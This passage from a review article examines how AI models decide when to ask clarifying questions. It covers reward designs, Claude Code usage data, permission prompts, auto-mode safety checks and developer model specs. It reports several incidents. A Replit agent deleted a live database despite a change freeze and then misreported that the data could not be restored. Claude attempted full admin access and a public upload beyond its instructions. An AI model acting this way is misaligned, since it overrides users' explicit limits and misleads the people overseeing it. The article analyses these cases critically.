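2. GPT-5 wrote three shortened versions of each of 500 issues, leaving out different categories.
3. A coding agent attempted 700 of these versions without asking anything. It solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full descriptions.
4. Statistical models learned to predict success from the categories present in each description. The researchers then calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input joins each possible combination of the others.

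When the values were scaled to add up to 1, error information such as a crash message had a weight of 0.34. Implementation details had 0.18, software versions 0.16, steps to reproduce the problem 0.14, expected behavior 0.11 and external references 0.07.

These weights come from results on real tasks, so they are closer to the value of information than a likelihood reward is. But each weight is an average over many issues, so a question about an error message gets the same weight whether or not the agent could fix that particular bug without that information. The calculation also ignores the sign of each effect, so a category that made the agent less successful would still get a positive weight. The margins of error overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order of the weights as only indicative.

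They also argue that the information most often missing is not the most useful. In their text, expected behavior is missing from 65% of the unclear issues and error information from 33%, but their table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful.

A question about an important fact doesn't help if the user can't answer it. GPT-5 checked each question against the full and shortened versions of the issue, and counted it as answerable if only the full version contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to ask for things a user can see or copy, such as a stack trace or the Python version, while unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internal workings. The test is rough because a real user may know things they left out of the original issue, or may be able to run a command and report the result.

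CLARITI, the question writer that the researchers trained, is based on Qwen3 8B. It learned from 3,000 examples and then practiced on 1,000 issues with the reward

R = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance).

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or questions asked about other issues. If either is below half, the scoring stops. Answerability is the share of questions that the full issue answers, and relevance is the average weight of their categories.

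Because relevance is the average weight of the questions asked, a second useful question can lower the reward. A single perfect question about an error earns ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.34), or 0.835. Adding an equally good question about the software version lowers the average weight to 0.25 and the reward to 0.813, even if the agent needs both facts. Unlike Ask-F1, the reward has no term for the share of missing facts the agent finds. Still, the model asked more questions after this training than before.

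In the test, each question writer asked all its questions before the coding agent began work on 250 issues:

| Question writer | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI before the reward | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
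| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| None, full description | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three issues, so the better evidence for the method is that it did as well with 41% fewer questions. Nearly two thirds of those questions still couldn't be answered from the full issue. The relevance term seems to have helped, though the version without it also asked fewer questions, which may explain part of the difference.

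The reward's components are only loosely related to success. Before it was trained with the reward, CLARITI scored almost the same as GPT-5 on answerability and relevance, but the agent solved 11 percentage points fewer issues with CLARITI than with GPT-5. The number of useful answers probably matters too, and the reward doesn't measure that.

### A fixed question writer and a trained choice

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested a decision reward in November 2026 on a task where it is easy to calculate. A shopper refers to an item in a store, and the assistant has a list of the items they could mean. It can ask up to three questions about features such as brand, size or position, or it can name an item and finish. The right item earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each question subtracts 0.1, so the average reward is

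R = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions.

BACE separates writing a question from deciding to ask it. At each turn, a frozen copy of Qwen2.5 7B drafts one question and one answer. A small trained component, the chooser, estimates the total reward each would lead to and picks the one with the higher estimate. The chooser also uses a record of which items are still possible and an estimate of how much uncertainty would remain after the question.

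The chooser's initial training comes close to measuring the value of a question directly. At each turn in 150 conversations, the researchers copied the simulated store and tried both answering immediately and asking one question first. The chooser learned to predict the total for each option and the difference between the two totals, which is the question's net value if the assistant asks nothing more before answering. It then practiced on about 11,000 conversations.

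The results below are for 2,483 test conversations. GRPO and ArCHer are reinforcement learning methods that also retrain the model that writes the questions.

| Method | Correct | Questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 79.2% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Untrained model | 78.2% | 0.79 | 0.486 |
| Always ask once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.684 |
| Imitate an oracle | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0.926 |
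| ArCHer | 97.9% | 0.40 | 0.918 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.940 |

The untrained model earned less reward than one that never asked questions. It asked a question in 52% of the conversations that didn't need one and failed to ask in 74% of those that did. About 87% of its questions ruled out no items, and many were offers, such as to add something to the cart. Its prompt told it only to respond to the customer and didn't say it had to identify an item, so this result reflects its habits rather than its ability. When its instructions required exactly one question every time, the same model did better than one that never asked.

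A model trained to imitate an oracle scored within 0.002 of BACE. The oracle knows which item the shopper means and repeatedly asks about the feature that best narrows the list. BACE also depends on this oracle, because it uses the imitating model, frozen, as its question writer. A better test of the chooser used a weaker writer, trained without the extra synthetic conversations, which scored 0.908 alone and 0.945 with a chooser.

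The task makes it easy to decide when to ask. If the shopper's meaning is clear, the list has only one item. In over 99% of its decisions, BACE followed the rule of asking until one item was left. With two equally likely items, guessing has an expected value of 0, and a question that identifies the item raises it to 1. So asking is right whenever the penalty for a question is below 1, and the test can't show whether the chooser would respond sensibly to a higher penalty.

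The reward can also favor questions that make no difference to the shopper. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper asks how highly rated "that one" is, which could refer to any of seven items. After the assistant asks about available sizes, two items remain, both rated 2.9. The assistant could now tell the shopper the rating, but the task requires it to name the item, so it earns a higher reward on average by asking another question.

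### Labels from disagreement between models

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, August 2026) trained a model without true goals or human labels. Five language models answered each request, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. The threshold for labeling a request unclear was 0.45 nats. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 nats, so one differing answer was enough.

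Another model judged separately whether the request lacked essential information. It disagreed with the entropy label for 52% of the training examples, and a further model decided those cases. For unclear requests, a model wrote three questions with simulated replies, and the five models answered again after each reply. The question that reduced the entropy most became the training target.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these examples. On CLAMBER, a test in which half the requests need clarification, the model correctly chose whether to ask 65.2% of the time, up from 54.9% before training. ClariLM, an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples, got 64.2%. On IN3, a test of vague tasks, CLAIM got 87.0%, but 88.0% of the requests need clarification, so asking every time would have scored slightly higher.

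Entropy alone was a poor guide to whether a question was needed. A model trained only on the entropy labels got 48.6% on CLAMBER, slightly worse than chance, while one trained on the combined labels got 62.0% before reinforcement learning. Entropy can be high when five models suggest different gifts that would all please the user, and low when they all make the same wrong assumption. Entropy was more useful for choosing between questions. On a third test, it raised the share of questions about the right kind of missing information from 43% to 55%.

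### Certainty, decisions and ease of learning

The two replies from the start of this section show what each score measures. The table gives the gain from asking over answering at once, for a one-token answer that scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong under CIGAsk. The CIGAsk figures don't include the comparison with other attempts.

| Score | 60% to 90%, same answer | 40% to 60%, answer corrected |
|---|---|---|
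| Information Gain Reward | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CIGAsk, label says ambiguous | 0.72 | 1.72 |
| CIGAsk, label says clear | −0.18 | 0.82 |
| BACE | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| CLAIM, fall in entropy | 0.35 | 0 |

BACE's reward depends on the decision, while the Information Gain Reward depends on the probability of the truth. CIGAsk mixes the two, but its label can mark a question as worthwhile even when the answer stays the same. CLAIM's measure ranks the replies in the wrong order for this decision because a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split are equally uncertain. CLARITI's reward is not in the table because it depends on the question's topic and whether the user could answer it, not on these probabilities.

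The main argument for likelihood rewards is that they are denser, meaning they give the model useful feedback on more of its questions. Suppose one reply raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 45%, and the next raises it to 70%. Only the second reply changes the model's answer, but it might not have done so without the first. A likelihood reward gives the two replies 0.41 and 0.44. A reward based on whether each reply changes the answer would give them −0.1 and 1.9.

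A reward for the final outcome covers both questions but doesn't show how much each contributed. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that in GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a task if every attempt at it earns the same total. Without a likelihood reward, CIGAsk's 3B model scored close to zero after asking, which suggests that this can be a serious problem for a small model.

Even so, an easily learned reward can teach the wrong habit, as the repeated requests for "additional information" showed. A reasonable compromise would be to compare possible questions by likelihood, but decide whether to ask at all by the final outcome minus a penalty for asking. CIGAsk already does roughly this, but with an ambiguity bonus in place of a penalty based on the user's time. BACE has an explicit penalty and learns to predict later rewards, which lets it credit an early question without using likelihood.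 However, it started with a good question writer, and its task allowed at most three questions.

### What training requires

All five methods can run without the true answer once training is over, but most need it during training:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Correct answer, true intent and ambiguity label | Request and any source document |
| Information Gain Reward | Full statement of the user's goal | Conversation and tool results |
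| CLARITI | Complete version of each issue, and test results to set the weights | Incomplete issue |
| BACE | Correct item, and an oracle to train the question writer | Conversation and list of possible items |
| CLAIM | Answers and judgments from other models | Request |

A company's records of real conversations rarely state everything the user wanted. They may show that a customer returned the shoes or corrected the assistant, which is closer to the outcome used in BACE's reward. But they don't show what would have happened if the assistant had asked a question instead of acting. BACE could try both options only because it used a simulated store.

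A company could instead train on simulated users and hope that the skill transfers. In the Information Gain Reward, training on retail tasks also helped with airline tasks, which is some evidence of transfer, though the test used simulated users too. CIGAsk's 7B model asked about only 5.6% and 9.4% of the requests in two general-knowledge tests it hadn't trained on. With questions turned off, it remained about as accurate as the original model, but that doesn't show that its questions helped.

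The quality of the simulated user also matters. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3B model in that role, CIGAsk's score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous requests, the 3B model's reply matched the user's true intent only once. A misleading reply can lower the likelihood of the right answer and so penalize a good question.

Li and colleagues suggest training without ambiguity labels by estimating ambiguity from the variation in a model's own answers. CLAIM's poor results with entropy labels alone are a reason to doubt this approach, although CLAIM compared answers from different models rather than repeated answers from one.

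Of the four main methods, only BACE has a published reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for every question. A company could set this penalty to reflect the value of its users' time, but the chooser doesn't take the penalty as an input, so it would need retraining for users with more or less patience. SGP, an earlier method that Li and colleagues compare with CIGAsk, trains a model whose behavior can be adjusted to different penalties.

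## Coding agents in everyday use

Benchmark designers deliberately leave information out of a task and know which questions would recover it. Ordinary programming work isn't set up this way, so the evidence from everyday use consists of company logs, published rules and accounts of what went wrong. Much of it concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It counts questions per turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

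On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures from the study quoted by the software company Cosmic. It asked less than half as often on the simplest tasks, so in under 8.2% of turns.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But a complex turn also contains more decisions. If it has five times as many decisions as a simple turn but only twice as many questions, Claude is asking about a smaller share of them. Anthropic adds that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything, could affect the rate.

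The study also grouped the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
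| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify the request, which is the kind of stop most benchmarks test. Claude classified the stops, so this share is approximate.

The closest measure of how often agents failed to ask a needed question is the 32% of interruptions in which people supplied context or corrections. If that share also holds for the most complex tasks, people interrupted for this reason in about 2.3% of turns on those tasks. Some of these interruptions corrected plain mistakes that no question would have prevented, but the figure leaves out wrong guesses that nobody noticed.

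A higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent is asking too little. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, but experienced users were also twice as likely to let Claude run without approving each action. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in.

The logs don't record what Claude would have done without an answer, so they can't be used to tell whether a question was needed. When Claude offers a choice between two approaches, the user may pick the one Claude would have chosen anyway. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by having Claude record its preferred option before it asks. The study doesn't include this estimate, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

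The March to November 2026 entries in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) announce new models and changes to the rules for their behavior, but none reports how often a model asks needless questions or fails to ask useful ones.

### Permission prompts that people almost always approve

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The product triggers these prompts regardless of how sure the model is. flowhat-blog (2026) reported in March that, according to Anthropic, users approved 93% of them. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

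At a 97% approval rate, only three prompts in 100 change what the agent does next. This suggests that most of them were not worth the interruption, but it doesn't prove that every one was unnecessary, since a rare refusal may prevent a large loss. If each prompt takes five seconds of the user's attention, users spend just under three minutes on prompts for each one they refuse, so the prompts are worthwhile if the average refusal saves more than that much work. Stopping the agent from editing the wrong file might not save that much, but stopping it from deleting a customer database could save more time than thousands of prompts take.

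The average also combines very different actions. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A question is usually less useful when the user can undo the action, so a small share of the prompts may provide most of the benefit.

A high approval rate can also mean that people have stopped reading the permission prompts. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

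If refusing a dangerous command prevents a loss of 100, a prompt about it is worth about 17 early in the session and 5 later on. The drop suggests that needless prompts waste time and also make people's later answers less reliable. A calculation that values each question separately leaves out the effect on later answers. However, the testers' own projects were not at risk, so people may be more careful at work.

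Anthropic's solution was auto mode, which it made the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. An automated check allows most actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

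The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. The testers caught only six that it missed, so keeping their prompts too would have raised the total to 89.6%. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so it also matters how often this one blocks safe actions. In March, Anthropic put that rate at about 0.4% in real use, but the company has changed the check since.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

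People pay more attention to other kinds of questions than to permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which makes a plan 13 times as likely as a permission prompt to change what the agent does. A plan also comes before the work, when changes take less effort. Some of the rejected plans may have been bad, but the figure at least shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes.

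### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI last revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. The new version tells the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request and, if the request is ambiguous, to cover every reading if possible. The model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

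Covering every interpretation of an ambiguous request works well for answers, as it did for the bartender who listed all the drinks. It's less useful for actions, since an agent can't both delete a folder and keep it.

The October 2025 version was closer to decision theory. In it, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. An action is sensitive to an assumption if a decision-relevant unknown could change it. OpenAI's example of a misunderstanding was an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files.

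OpenAI doesn't want its agents to ask about everything, though. In March 2026, it wrote that it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule about stating assumptions and asking questions was only a guideline in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. A guideline is the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, and context alone can override it.

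Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is more explicit that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It encourages Claude to reduce the delay, for example by sending a question and continuing to work, or by making a choice that is clear to the user and easy to reverse. Claude should be especially careful before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

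In the folder example, an agent following this guidance would archive the folder, tell the user and carry on, then ask before permanently deleting anything. The value-of-information calculation gives a similar result, although when the user could answer quickly, archiving without asking gives up some of the benefit of asking. The Model Spec's rules on side effects and safer alternatives could lead to the same behavior. Neither document sets a probability or a size of loss at which the model should stop, so two models could follow the same guidance and ask at very different rates.

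The October revision also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the Spec's highest level of authority, which users can't override, to one they can. A user can now tell an agent to proceed without checking. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference.

Models may not behave as their developers' written guidance describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' guidelines and found consistent gaps, though those models are now old and the test covered many kinds of behavior besides asking questions. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, including to generate example conversations and to rank possible replies. It can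 therefore influence when Claude asks questions, but no published figure separates its effect from that of the rest of the training.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He reported that the agent had deleted the app's live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

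Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database, "panicked" and run a command without permission. It also acknowledged a written instruction to make no more changes without explicit approval. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he tried the rollback feature and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change any code. Masad pointed to existing backups, promised to make the agent search Replit's documentation, and offered Lemkin a refund.

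On this evidence, the deletion happened mainly because the agent disregarded an instruction. The obvious question to ask was whether it could change the database, and Lemkin had already said no. Asking again would have made no difference, whether the agent was going to obey the freeze or ignore the reply.

The agent does seem to have lacked some facts. It may not have understood what the empty results meant or that its command would affect live data. If there had been no freeze, asking about either could have been very valuable. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, but it could have found the answer in Replit's documentation without asking Lemkin.

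The freeze may also have dropped out of the text the model was working from by the time it ran the command. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, and products often shorten the record of a long session. In that case, asking for permission would have recovered the instruction. The public accounts don't show whether this happened.

Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything, because a model asked why it deleted a database will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the action. The fact that Lemkin had imposed a freeze and the agent made the change anyway is stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation.

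Most of Replit's remedies would work even if the agent never learned to ask better questions. Separate databases keep development mistakes from reaching live data, a planning mode enforces a freeze that the agent could otherwise ignore, and backups make deletions reversible.

Anthropic reports a similar near miss from its own offices. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the action. The employee had already specified read-only access, so Claude didn't need to ask how much access to grant.

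In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. This question was useful because the original instruction didn't cover what to do if the upload failed.

### Six rounds of tests on the wrong patient

In a case from September 2026, an unasked question was more clearly the cause, although it did much less damage. The developer Roland Leth was using Claude Code to build a food journal app that identifies which food is causing a person's symptoms. To test it, they generated diaries for imaginary people, each with a food chosen as the cause of the symptoms, and checked whether the app found it.

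In *The model won't question your premise*, Leth (2026) explains that the planted food made the imaginary person ill about half the times they ate it. The model, not Leth, had chosen that figure. It didn't point this out, and it treated the figure as settled in later sessions. But someone who falls ill every other time they eat a food would probably notice without an app. Leth's intended users have milder reactions that are hard to separate from the effects of everything else they eat.

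Leth ran six rounds of tests and adjusted the app after each one. The tests depended on a figure for how often the food should cause symptoms. When Leth finally lowered that figure to something realistic, the earlier results no longer held and the app stopped looking dependable. Asking Leth for the figure would have taken a few seconds. They knew roughly what it should be, and their answer would have changed every later test.

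This is one developer's account of a personal project, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates how users can fail to notice in ordinary work that an agent has asked too few questions. The code ran, the tests passed, and each round produced results that Leth could act on. Leth didn't know there was anything to correct, so Anthropic's logs would not have shown an interruption either.

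In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (Leth, 2026), Claude Code proposed storing a user's list of categories in another app's settings. It was Leth, rather than the model, who asked what would happen with two devices. The settings didn't sync between devices, so the categories wouldn't either, and the answer led to a different storage design.

Leth's explanation is that a plan presents careful choices and arbitrary defaults in the same confident tone, so a reviewer can't tell which ones to question. An agent could list the defaults it has chosen instead of asking about each one. The user could then correct the 50% figure in one message, and the agent wouldn't have to wait for replies about the rest.
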